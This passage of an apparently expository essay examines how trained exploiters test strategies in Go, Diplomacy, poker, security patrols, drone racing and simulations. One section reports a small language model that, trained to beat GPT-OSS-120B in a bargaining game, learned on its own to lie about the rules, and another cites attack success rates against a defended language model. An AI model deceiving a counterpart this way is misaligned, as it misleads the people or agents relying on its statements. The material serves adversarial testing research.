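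$$P(\text{weakness} \mid \text{failed search}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

If the prior probability of a serious weakness is 50%, then 50 of 100 such strategies have one. An exploiter with a detection rate of 80% finds the weakness in 40 of them and misses it in 10. The search therefore fails for 60 strategies, 50 without a serious weakness and 10 with one, so a failed search lowers the probability of a weakness from 50% to about 17%. With a detection rate of 20%, the exploiter misses 40 of the 50, and the probability falls only to 40 in 90, or about 44%.

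| Probability of a weakness beforehand | After failure, $d$ = 20% | $d$ = 50% | $d$ = 80% | $d$ = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 64% | 31% |

The prior probability of a weakness matters as much as the exploiter does, and for neural networks 50% is probably too low. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI wrote that it knew of no machine-learning system solving a non-trivial problem that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work, and several people at FAR.AI worked on the KataGo attacks, so they may not be the most neutral judges. But if the prior is nearer 90%, a weakness remains more likely than not even after a search with an 80% detection rate has failed. Lowering the probability from 90% to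 5% would take a detection rate of about 99.4%.

The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as a serious weakness. For example, "Does any opponent win more than half its games against this program at 4,096 visits?" is a question with a definite answer. If the tester looks only for opponents that win nearly every time, a failed search doesn't rule out opponents that win 60%.

### Estimating the detection rate

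To estimate the detection rate $d$, which a failed search doesn't reveal, a tester can plant a known flaw in each of several strategies like the one under test. A Go program, for example, might be trained to misjudge one kind of corner position. Someone who doesn't know the flaws then runs the exploiter with the budget planned for the real test, and the share of planted flaws it finds is an estimate of $d$. Timbers and colleagues did something similar when they tried their exploiter on strategies they had deliberately left unfinished, and the takeover-auction study did so by mixing random moves into good play.

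A handful of planted flaws gives only a rough estimate of an exploiter's detection rate. If the exploiter finds 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If the probability of a weakness was 50% before the search, a failed search could leave it anywhere from about 2% to 36%.

Natural weaknesses that somebody has already found are another source of estimates. Tseng and colleagues' arms race produced failed searches against programs that turned out to be flawed. In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did relatively badly against the program it had trained to beat. The ninth-round attacker later beat all of those programs, even when the programs used a lot of search, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three attackers had got stuck during training. Three misses in nine give a detection rate of about two thirds, so a failed search would lower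 a 50% prior that a program is flawed to 25%. This crude figure probably overstates how well a search from scratch would do, because each attacker started from the previous one and the first already knew the loop attack.

The tester can also plot the exploiter's success against the computing power it has used. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, a longer run would probably do better. KataGo's attacker had used 164 days on one graphics processor when it first beat a KataGo limited to one visit (search step) per move, and it went on to use 2,223. A tester who could afford only 164 days would have had little reason to expect the attacker's later 97% win rate against a superhuman version.

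Flat curves are harder to interpret. Tseng and colleagues' separately trained attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits, but levelled off at 4% at 4,096 visits. The ninth-round attacker, which had used about five times as much computing power, won 59% against the same program at 4,096 visits, so the first attacker had stopped improving while the program still had weaknesses. A tester who had seen only the 4% figure might have called the program robust at that setting. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots against simulated attackers, describes a related problem in which the attacker stops improving and the robot becomes robust only to that weak attacker.

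The 81% at 512 visits was a useful warning. A tester can look for such warnings on purpose by running the exploiter against weakened versions of the target. An attack that beats a program when the program searches less may reveal a flaw that extra search only partly hides.

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the least computing power needed to train a successful attacker, as a share of what the target's training used. If success means winning half the games and both players search equally, this share can't exceed 100%, because the attacker could repeat the target's training and become its equal. A tester can use this limit to spot a bad search for an exploiter. An exploiter that has used as much computing power as its target and still loses most of its games under equal conditions has done worse than a copy of the target would, so its failure is better evidence of a weak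 exploiter than of a robust target.

### Why the estimate may be too high

Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to remove easily discovered exploits, since the agent learns to answer them in training. Planted flaws haven't been filtered this way. A tester can reduce this bias by planting flaws before training finishes and keeping only those that survive, or by making them depend on long sequences of moves, as the loop attack does. The bias could also run the other way, because a tester can plant a flaw so obscure that no search would find it. But people trying to think of realistic weaknesses are likely to think of the kind they already know how to look for.

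Repeating a failed search may add little evidence. If five independent runs each have a 20% chance of finding an existing weakness, together they would find it 67% of the time, so five failures would lower a 50% prior probability of a weakness to about 25%. But runs that differ only in their random seed may well all fail for the same reason. In that case, the last four add nothing, and the probability stays at 44%, its value after the first failure.

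Using several different methods is a better safeguard. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), four ways of attacking one defended language model succeeded between 7% and 25% of the time, and the attacker trained alongside the defence succeeded only 11% of the time. A tester who relied on that attacker would have found less than half the success rate of the strongest attack. For games, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that searches directly, without training, for varied situations in which an agent plays badly. It is less likely to get stuck for the reasons that a trial-and-error exploiter does, though it may miss attacks that take a long time to set up.

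Different methods can still fail for the same reason. A tester can check for this by running them all on the same planted flaws and counting how often they miss the same ones. Suppose two methods each find 60% of the flaws. If their misses were independent, they would both miss 16% and together find 84%. If they both miss 35%, together they find only 65%, just five percentage points more than one method alone, and the tester should use 65% in the calculation.

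## When the other players are not pure enemies

In poker, Go and StarCraft II, the strategy under test loses whatever an exploiter wins. Much strategic advice concerns situations where this isn't true. An employer and a union can both gain from a deal and both lose from a strike, and most markets have more than two firms. Exploiters can still find real weaknesses there, but a low exploitability score no longer guarantees a payoff. Two of the method's premises also need more care: that a strategy's worth lies in its results against opponents who respond to it (premise 1), and that the opponents tried represent those that matter (premise 3).

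### Why the zero-sum guarantee fails

The two hunters in the earlier example can share a deer worth 2 to each of them or settle for hares worth 1. Both hunting the deer is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares, because neither hunter gains by switching alone. The two equilibria have different payoffs, so the game has no single value from which to measure a best responder's gain. A hunter who goes after the deer is playing an equilibrium strategy, but she gets 0 if her partner hunts hares, which is also an equilibrium strategy. That can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

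The zero-sum guarantee also relied on the opponent's best response being the reply that leaves the player with the least. Once interests partly agree, the opponent that does best for itself and the opponent that does the most harm can be different. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose they play ten rounds, and compare a player who always defects with one who plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Their average payoffs per round are:

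| Strategy | Against the most harmful opponent | Against an opponent out for itself | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The most harmful opponent defects in every round, so tit-for-tat gets nothing in the first round and 1 in each of the others. An opponent that maximizes its own score cooperates with tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, when it's too late to retaliate. Testing against an exploiter trained to do harm would therefore rank constant defection slightly above tit-for-tat, while testing against one trained to earn as much as it can would rank tit-for-tat far higher. The tester has to choose which objective to train the exploiter on, a choice that doesn't arise in Go.

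The exploiter's own winnings can also be misleading. The selfish opponent averages 3.2 a round against tit-for-tat and only 1 against constant defection. A tester who treated those winnings as damage would wrongly conclude that tit-for-tat was hurt more, so she should look at what the tested strategy earns.

A third player causes a different problem, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. Suppose three players each point at one of the others. If two point at each other, the third pays them 1 each. Pointing at random with equal odds is an equilibrium. An exploiter facing two frozen copies of this strategy averages 0 whatever it does, so the strategy's measured exploitability is zero. But if two players always point at each other, the third loses 2 every round, whatever strategy it uses.

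*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) identifies a class of multiplayer games in which self-play does lead to strategies with limited vulnerability. The game must be close to a collection of separate two-player games, each with a fixed total payoff, and the equilibria of the whole game must be close to equilibria of each two-player game. The pointing game doesn't divide this way, because whether one player pays depends on what the other two do to each other.

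### Exploiters in Diplomacy

Diplomacy, a seven-player board game about the great powers of Europe, depends heavily on this kind of alliance. A player needs 18 of the map's 34 supply centres to win. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails unless another unit supports it, and the supporting unit may belong to another player. Everybody writes down their orders and reveals them at the same time. Only one player can win outright, but hardly anyone wins without help. In the no-press version, players can't talk and have to show their intentions through their moves.

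Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, 2020) trained agents that started by imitating human games. They then tested each agent by putting one exploiter in a game with six copies of that agent. A seventh copy would score 14.3% on average, so a higher score for the exploiter is a sign of weakness in the agent.

The exploiter, called Sampled Best Response, looks one turn ahead. It draws up to 256 possible sets of orders for its own units, along with one, two or four samples of what the six copies might order. A neural network estimates how good the resulting positions are, and the exploiter plays the orders with the best average estimate. Anthony and colleagues used two versions, and the first, a "few-shot" exploiter, took its candidate orders from a network that imitates people and its estimates from an unrelated training run.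 The stronger exploiter also drew candidates from the target's network and used the target's estimates.

They tested three agents. One had learned by answering the latest version of itself (iterated best response), and the other two used versions of fictitious play. The table shows by how many percentage points each exploiter beat an even share:

| Agent | Few-shot, 1 sample | Few-shot, 4 samples | Stronger, 1 sample | Stronger, 4 samples |
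|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | 0.8 | 12.9 | 16.0 | 34.1 |
| Fictitious play, first version | 10.7 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| Fictitious play, second version | 2.1 | 14.0 | 22.3 | 41.1 |

Anthony and colleagues report that their strongest exploiters scored 48%, although the last figure in the table implies about 55%. Either way, the agents were easy to exploit. A tester with only the weakest exploiter would have measured 0.8 points against the first agent, with a margin of error of 0.9, and found nothing wrong with it. The few-shot exploiter also did worse as training went on, while the strongest exploit stayed about as effective.

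The second fictitious-play agent was the best of the three in ordinary matches, but the stronger exploiter won the most from it. The exploiter uses its target's estimates of positions, and a better player supplies better estimates, so the larger winnings don't necessarily mean that this agent had more weaknesses.

Anthony and colleagues warn that a low exploiter score can be misleading. Six copies of an agent could all play moves fixed in advance, notice when the seventh player deviates, and unite to destroy it. The exploiter would score close to zero, so the agent would look unexploitable. But one such agent among six strangers would play poorly, because it would have no copies to unite with and no plan except its fixed moves. The test measures how well six copies defend against an intruder, whereas somebody who follows a recommended strategy in a real negotiation will usually be the only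 one following it.

### Testing SearchBot through an imitation

In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) dealt with this worry by testing their agent, SearchBot, in both positions. SearchBot starts from a "blueprint", a network trained on 46,148 human games. Each turn, it takes every player's most likely orders according to the blueprint and computes an approximate equilibrium among them, assuming everyone follows the blueprint afterwards. It played 116 games anonymously against people on a Diplomacy website, where its average score was 26.6% and it ranked 17th of 901 players. It had no copies of itself to ally with in those games, so its strength there didn't depend on them.

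To look for weaknesses, Gray and colleagues trained an exploiter by reinforcement learning against six frozen copies of its target. SearchBot needs at least a minute per turn, which made this kind of training too expensive. They therefore trained a faster network to imitate SearchBot's play and attacked the imitation. The exploiter scored at least 42% against the imitation and at least 54% against the blueprint. (These figures aren't comparable with Anthony and colleagues' because the two teams scored unfinished games differently.)

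Gray and colleagues argue that SearchBot is almost certainly less exploitable than its imitation, which is the weaker player. That's likely, but the exploiter never played SearchBot, so 42% is neither a lower nor an upper bound on what an exploiter could score against it. The weaknesses the exploiter found may come from errors in the imitation, and SearchBot may have weaknesses that the imitation didn't pick up.

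The players who finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention tested the real SearchBot. Between them, they played 35 games against six copies of each program. Their average score was 39.1% against an older program called DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. Gray and colleagues conclude that expert humans can't exploit SearchBot.

This implies little about a trained exploiter, as the blueprint results show. Against the blueprint, the champions scored 8 points above an even share, while the trained exploiter scored 40 points above. Even the trained exploiter may have missed a lot, because a program that only looked one turn ahead for the best reply to the blueprint scored 69%. However, the blueprint randomised less in those games, which makes it easier to exploit.

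Gray and colleagues also checked for the hunters' problem of incompatible equilibria. If each copy of SearchBot ran its own search and found a different equilibrium, their combined play might not be an equilibrium. They averaged the strategies from independent searches, and the average was about as close to equilibrium as the individual strategies. The test covered only the choice of orders on a single turn, among players who all use the same search. Human opponents might still be playing a different equilibrium, which is one reason to start from a network trained on human games.

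### Exploiters against language models

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained exploiters in a bargaining game, Trust-and-Split. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their demands. Both players see the hands and demands before the next round.

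The players get the highest total if they tell each other the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more. That total is 100 a round, or 50 each on average. If both always demand everything, they average 27.5 each.

Piche and colleagues froze OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and trained a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to earn as much as it could against it. Averaged over three runs, the small model began to exploit the large one after about 50 training steps, and the gap kept widening. In some conversations the small model misstated the rules. Holding scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beats rock and that it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. In the example that Piche and colleagues examined, the large model's reasoning dealt with arithmetic and didn't address the possibility that the other player might be lying.

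A single run against another OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, followed the same pattern after about 150 steps. Both targets were 2025 models running at low reasoning effort. With more reasoning, they might well have caught a false statement about rock-paper-scissors, so the experiment is weak evidence of how current models would do at full effort. Still, the exploiter came up with the lie without anyone suggesting it, and someone checking a model's negotiating advice would want that kind of discovery.

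Piche and colleagues also wanted agents that cooperate without letting others exploit them. They adapted Advantage Alignment, a training method that takes account of how an action affects the other player. An action's advantage, $A$, is how much better it turned out for a player than average. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses

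$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k,$$

where $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ are the agent's and the other player's advantages in round $t$, $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives older rounds less weight, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has done well recently, the sum is positive, and training strengthens actions that also help the other player. If the agent has done badly, the sum is negative, and training strengthens actions that hurt the other player. The agent ends up playing something like tit-for-tat. With $\beta$ at zero, every run ended in greedy play.

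These were the average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split. Piche and colleagues had trained the greedy agents to maximise their own reward and the cooperators to maximise the total:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
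| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against a greedy opponent, an Advantage Alignment agent earns only 1.3 less per round than a greedy agent would. Paired with another of its kind, it earns 14 more than two greedy agents would. It also somewhat exploits unconditional cooperators.

Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new exploiters against them, averaging the results over eight runs. The exploiters learned to cooperate because nothing else gave them a higher reward. The same kind of training had produced agents that exploited GPT-OSS-120B, so the exploiters weren't simply too weak to exploit anything. But they were small models trained with one learning method, and Piche and colleagues don't claim a worst-case guarantee, which they say isn't straightforward to define in general-sum games.

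Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs had failed and produced greedy agents. An exploiter test wouldn't have caught this. The best reply to an agent that always demands ten coins is to demand ten as well, so an exploiter gains nothing from a greedy agent beyond what greedy players already get. The failure shows up only when these agents play a willing partner and earn about 27.5 where they could have earned much more. (The method may also depend on the model. When Piche and colleagues tried it on one from a different family, Olmo 3, with the same settings, all three runs broke down.)

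### Free-riders in a fair team

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026), a small study of fairness, makes the same point about waste. Six agents share a resource over 100 steps. At each step, every agent either claims one unit or yields. A lone claimer gets the whole unit. If several claim, a fraction $c$ of the unit is lost and they split the rest. If nobody claims, the unit goes to whoever has the least. A fair team that always yields does well until one selfish agent joins and claims every unit.

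Savcı's free-ride factor is the selfish agent's share of everything delivered, divided by a fair share. A factor of 1 is fair, and 6 means the selfish agent took everything. The poorer agent always gains by contesting a claim, because it gets $(1-c)/2$ instead of nothing. But contesting wastes part of the resource, so the team should do it only when an agent is free-riding.

Two existing methods for training fair teams failed in opposite ways. Agents trained with the first always yielded, so they wasted nothing but had a free-ride factor of 6. Those trained with the second claimed at every step, which lowered the factor to 1.0 but wasted 90% of the resource at $c = 0.9$. A tester who looked only at exploitability would have chosen the second team.

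Savcı trained his own agents either against a fixed opponent that always claims or against a growing league of learned exploiters. He then froze the agents and trained a new exploiter against them:

| Fraction lost when several claim ($c$) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against a fixed claimer, new exploiter | 1.90 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| Trained against learned exploiters, new exploiter | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
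| Trained against learned exploiters, opponent that always claims | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

Training against learned exploiters cut the factor from 1.90–2.24 to 1.20–1.51, and the agents wasted almost nothing when nobody was free-riding. In the two settings where Savcı compared them, training alongside one or four learning opponents worked about as well as using a league.

The last row looks worse because an opponent that always claims ignores punishment. Savcı says his agents deter free-riders but aren't immune to them. The new exploiters had behaved like the selfish opponent playing against tit-for-tat, yielding for most of the game and claiming mainly in the last quarter, when the team had little time left to respond.

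Part of the gap between the last two rows may come from the measure, because the exploiter maximises the amount it collects while the free-ride factor is about shares. Suppose one teammate contests every claim at $c = 0.9$. An opponent that always claims then collects 5 units in 100 steps, half of the 10 units delivered, for a factor of 3. By taking its turn, it would have collected about 17 units with a factor of 1. The stubborn opponent hurts the team far more but also ends up poorer itself. Whether that opponent matters depends on whether anyone would really behave that way. (This is one researcher's study of a few simple games, so the size of the improvement may not carry over elsewhere.)

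### Worst-case or likely opponents

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls behaviour like the stubborn claimer's self-sabotage, which it defines as acting against one's own interest in the underlying game because the training objective rewards it. A hunter trained to minimise his partner's payoff would leave her alone with the deer, giving up 1 so that she loses 2. In the paper's example, the adversary ruins a cooperative game whatever the other player does, so it can't be used to tell good partners from bad ones.

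The main objection to worst-case testing outside zero-sum games is that it can reject a strategy that earns a lot from cooperation because of an opponent that would have to hurt itself to do any damage. It also doesn't count how well a strategy does against the opponents it will probably meet.

The argument for worst-case testing is that nobody can list the likely opponents with confidence. A company preparing for a negotiation might not think of a counterpart who lies about the rules, and a test limited to the opponents it did think of would have missed the attack on GPT-OSS-120B. Gray and colleagues add that opponents change. If an agent does well, others will imitate it and some will look for ways to beat it, so a weakness that hardly anyone exploits today may cause large losses later.

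*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) restricts the adversary to choosing among cooperative partners produced by a generative model. The adversary looks for the partners an agent handles worst, but it can't change the model, so it can't create a saboteur. It also aims for high regret, the gap between what the agent earns with a partner and what the best possible agent would earn. A partner who spoils the game for everybody causes no regret, because even the best agent would do no better. The restriction works only as well as the model of partners, however, and a model of cooperative partners probably won't produce a convincing liar.

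The dispute also arises in poker, where equilibrium play is safe but earns less than it could from weak players. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent to win more from them. It practised against strong and outdated versions of itself and against simple programs with typical human faults, such as betting too often or folding too easily. It could also see earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with a six-card deck, it won about 1.1 big blinds per hand from the weak programs, compared with about 0.5 for an agent trained only in a league. It did equally well against weak programs it had not faced in training. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the earlier hands, its winnings fell by about half.

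The agent also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy, which Murgoci and colleagues take as evidence that it hadn't given up much strength. That check can't show whether the agent had become exploitable, since a rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock also breaks even against an equilibrium strategy. Almost all the weak programs in the evaluation played the same way throughout, so the results don't show what would happen against an opponent who pretended to be weak for fifty hands and then changed.

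Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player expects to meet a child who always plays rock, so she plays paper in 30% of rounds and picks at random with equal odds in the rest. She gains an average of 0.3 points a round against the child and loses 0.3 to anyone who always plays scissors. The change raises her average score if the child is the more likely opponent. A cautious player could decide how much she is willing to lose in the worst case, then choose the strategy that scores best against likely opponents within that limit. She would need a strong exploiter to enforce the limit, because her losses to a weak one would understate the worst case.

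Such a limit can also rule out cooperation. If the hunter insists on getting at least 1 whatever her partner does, she can never hunt the deer. Hunting the deer gives her more on average if her partner joins in more than half the time, but she can't learn from an exploiter how often he will.

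## Outside games: who writes the rules and who keeps the score

StarCraft II is a computer program, so its rules are exact and it determines the winner. Nobody has written such a program for a market, a diplomatic crisis or a war. To train an exploiter against a plan for one of these, people have to build a simulator and decide what counts as winning. Premises 4 and 5 depend on how well they do this. Premise 4 is that the simulator allows the moves that the world allows, and premise 5 is that people can score outcomes without relying on the judgment they meant to replace.

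A simulator can leave out moves that a real opponent could make, which makes a bad plan look safe. It can also include moves that nobody could carry out, which make a good plan look bad if the exploiter uses them and a bad plan look good if the plan relies on them. The payoffs can also omit things people care about, so that both sides play well toward the wrong goal.

### Patrols against a calculating attacker

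The most favourable cases are security games, which computer scientists use to plan patrols. The attacker in these games usually has so few options that software can find the best response exactly, so a weak exploiter is not a concern. Any serious mistake must come from the model or the payoffs.

Milind Tambe's research group built the first such system that anyone used in practice, as far as they know. It was called ARMOR, and it planned police patrols at Los Angeles airport from 2007. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, set out the model behind it. A defender has fewer patrols than targets and guards target $i$ with probability $c_i$. If the attacker strikes that target, the defender's expected payoff is

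$$c_i\,U_d^c(i) + (1-c_i)\,U_d^u(i),$$

where $U_d^c(i)$ is her payoff if a patrol is there and $U_d^u(i)$ her payoff if it isn't. The attacker has a similar formula with his own payoffs. He has watched the patrols for long enough to know the probabilities, but he doesn't know where the patrol will be today. He attacks the target that is best for him, and the defender chooses the probabilities that leave her best off after he does. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, meaning that one side commits first and the other responds. The attacker has the same job as an exploiter facing a frozen strategy.

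Suppose a defender has one patrol to protect two terminals. She loses 9 if an attack succeeds at terminal A, 3 if it succeeds at terminal B, and nothing if the attacked terminal is guarded. The attacker gains whatever she loses. If she always guards A, he attacks B and she loses 3. If she chooses a terminal by coin toss, he attacks A and she loses 4.5 on average. Her best schedule is to guard A 75% of the time, which makes her expected loss 2.25 whichever terminal he attacks.

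The software would report a worst case of 2.25, and within the model that is correct. But small errors in the model can double the real figure:

| What the model got wrong | Real loss with the 75% schedule | Best schedule after the correction | Loss with that schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker can strike both terminals at once | 4.5 | Always guard A | 3 |
| Emergencies call officers away from a third of their patrols at A | 4.5 | Always guard A | 3 |
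| An attack on B costs 6, not 3 | 4.5 | Guard A 60% of the time | 3.6 |

A better exploiter wouldn't find any of these errors, since the one in the model is already perfect.

All three kinds of error have counterparts in real systems. PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard has used to schedule patrols in the port of Boston since 2011, treats an attack as the choice of a single target (An, Shieh and colleagues, *PROTECT*, 2012). That may be a sensible simplification, but it means the system can't reveal a weakness to two simultaneous attacks.

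Tambe's group scheduled patrols on the Los Angeles rail network to catch people travelling without tickets. The first schedules called for moves that officers couldn't make, because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the patrols. Perrault and colleagues report that the group then replaced its model with one that allows for interruptions and gives officers their next action.

A contracted company of risk analysts set PROTECT's payoffs, valuing each target by factors such as economic damage, injury and loss of life. An and colleagues assumed a zero-sum game for simplicity, although earlier systems had allowed for attackers who might welcome the publicity from a failed attack. In the two-terminal example, the 75% schedule loses 2.25 whichever terminal the attacker prefers, so misjudging his preferences would not harm the defender. Misjudging her own losses does harm her, as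 the last row of the table shows.

PROTECT still needs expert judgment, but the experts judge how much a target such as a ferry terminal is worth instead of whether a patrol schedule is sound. This seems like an improvement, because valuing a target is easier and one list of values is enough to compare every possible schedule.

### Attackers who make mistakes

The attacker in the basic model never makes a mistake. An and colleagues replaced him with one who follows quantal response, a model from behavioural economics in which people choose better options more often but not always. He attacks target $i$ with probability

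$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_a(i)}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_a(j)}},$$

where $U_a(i)$ is his expected payoff from attacking it. If $\lambda$ is zero he chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows he comes closer to always choosing the best target.

Nobody could measure $\lambda$ for terrorists. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with $\lambda = 0.5$ chooses almost at random, and one with $\lambda = 4$ is close to perfectly rational. Coast Guard experts suggested considering a broad range of values. An and colleagues chose 1.5 because planning for that value gave the best average result against attackers spread evenly between 0.5 and 4.

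In the two-terminal example, the best schedule against an attacker with $\lambda = 0.5$ is to guard A about 84% of the time, which lowers the expected loss from 2.25 to about 2.12. Against an attacker who makes no mistakes, the same schedule loses 2.52. The defender gives up some of her worst-case guarantee to do better against the opponent she expects, as a poker player does to exploit weak opponents.

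In simulations of Boston, PROTECT's schedules did better than schedules designed for a perfectly rational attacker across the whole range of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 4. The advantage grew when the crews didn't carry out the schedule exactly. A worst-case schedule tends to make several targets equally attractive, as in the two-terminal example, so a small lapse at any of them gives the attacker a better option. The simulations show that PROTECT doesn't depend much on the exact value of $\lambda$, but they can't show that real attackers follow quantal response, because all the simulated attackers did.

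### Evidence from the field

Attacks on airports and ports are so rare that counting them can't show whether patrols work. Los Angeles airport police used the ARMOR system for ten years, and they seized more firearms and drugs after they started using it.

The Coast Guard released more information about Boston. Its patrols there had peaked on one day of the week and dropped to very few on another, and they hadn't covered the valuable targets consistently. Under PROTECT the quiet day disappeared, and crews visited higher-value areas steadily through the week. A Coast Guard team that plays attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported illicit activity in the port, where no reports had been documented before. But the attacker team had also given crews better guidance on how to patrol, and An and colleagues credit the improvement to both the guidance and PROTECT.

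Fare evasion is common enough to study in an experiment. Over 21 days in 2013, Tambe's group compared the revised rail schedules with the usual ones, and officials caught significantly more evaders under the revised schedules. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), a review, describes the rail trial as the largest field evaluation of security games by duration and number of officials involved. This is the best field evidence for the approach, though the number of people caught is an imperfect measure of success because officials would catch nobody under a schedule that deterred everyone.

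Tambe's group trained a model on rangers' records to predict where poachers would set snares in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, then sent rangers to 27 areas over eight months. The rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the areas rated high-risk as in those rated low-risk. This is strong evidence that the model identified where poachers were operating, but the test didn't show where they would go once rangers regularly patrolled those places, which an exploiter would have to learn.

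### Racing drones

People can check a simulator's physics against measurements, and the physics doesn't change in response to a drone's strategy. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing policy that was trained entirely in simulation and then flown on real 220-gram drones. Its training opponents were earlier versions of itself in 75% of cases and otherwise came from 20 fixed policies, including four that had learned to fly as fast as possible without seeing other drones. None of the opponents was an exploiter trained to beat the policy.

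The real drones flew three-lap races on a 75-metre course, some of them against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. The figures are the average share of the race that each pilot finished before crashing:

| Race | Number of races | League-trained policy | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones, no human | 3 | 100% | – |
| Three drones, no human | 3 | 100% | – |
| Four drones, no human | 3 | 91% | – |
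| One drone against Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53% |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 4 | 92% | 58% |

The drones finished ahead of Schaepper in nearly every race. They could also observe more than he could, since a motion-capture system gave them every competitor's position and speed, while he flew by his drone's camera view.

The study's headline safety result, that league training cut collisions by half, comes from simulation. Averaged over races with different numbers of drones, the league-trained policy crashed 23% of the time, while the policies that ignored other drones crashed 78% of the time. Geles and colleagues report no real races for those policies, so the comparison depends on the simulator.

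There is some reason to trust the simulator. In simulation, four copies of the league-trained policy finished about 90% of the race on average, close to the real drones' 91%, although three races is a small sample. Geles and colleagues call their model of the airflow between drones "only a very coarse approximation", but they varied the simulated drones' physical properties during training so that the policy couldn't depend on one exact set of values.

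The opponents are a weaker part of the test. Schaepper was trying to win, not to make the drones crash, and he had only nine races against them. An exploiter might have found a manoeuvre that reliably forced the drones into a gate.

The study also shows how much the payoff matters. In the simulated four-drone races, the policies that ignored other drones took first place most often and also crashed most often. They may be the best choice if only first place counts, but probably not if the payoff includes the cost of the drones.

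### Simulated taxpayers

An economic simulator has to include people who respond to policy, and measurement helps much less in modeling them. The best-known attempt is Salesforce's AI Economist (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020). Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, while a learning planner set their income taxes. The workers kept adapting to the taxes, and some learned to avoid them. Salesforce reported that the planner's taxes produced a 16% better trade-off between equality and productivity than the alternatives, including a tax formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez.

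This was a useful test of a tax system against workers who respond to it, but they couldn't emigrate, hire an accountant or vote the planner out. Salesforce also had to decide how to weigh equality against output, and much of the disagreement about tax is over that choice.

In 2021 the same team applied the method to pandemic restrictions and subsidies in the United States, with a simulator fitted to real data. They checked that their policies still worked when the simulator's infection rate was wrong, but noted that governments hadn't widely adopted such methods. *LLM Economist* (Karten and colleagues, 2025) replaced the workers with language models given profiles based on US census statistics. This may make the workers' behaviour more varied, but someone still has to show that a language model responds to a tax rise as the person in its profile would.

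### Wargames with human judges

Military wargames usually rely on people to decide what happens. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe how the US Naval War College does this. Players write orders, adjudicators carry them out as competent subordinates would, and experts determine the results of any combat before the next turn.

The college's largest game, Global 21, involved over 700 people for nine 20-hour days. Simulation software helped adjudicate how forces found and tracked some of the ships. The college also tried AI tools to analyse the game during play. Compton and colleagues warn that such tools can have difficulty identifying which player decisions mattered.

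An exploiter can't train in a game that experts adjudicate. The exploiters that beat simulated robots needed 20 million time steps, and no panel could judge that many. Software has to adjudicate instead, so the test is only as good as the software's model of combat.

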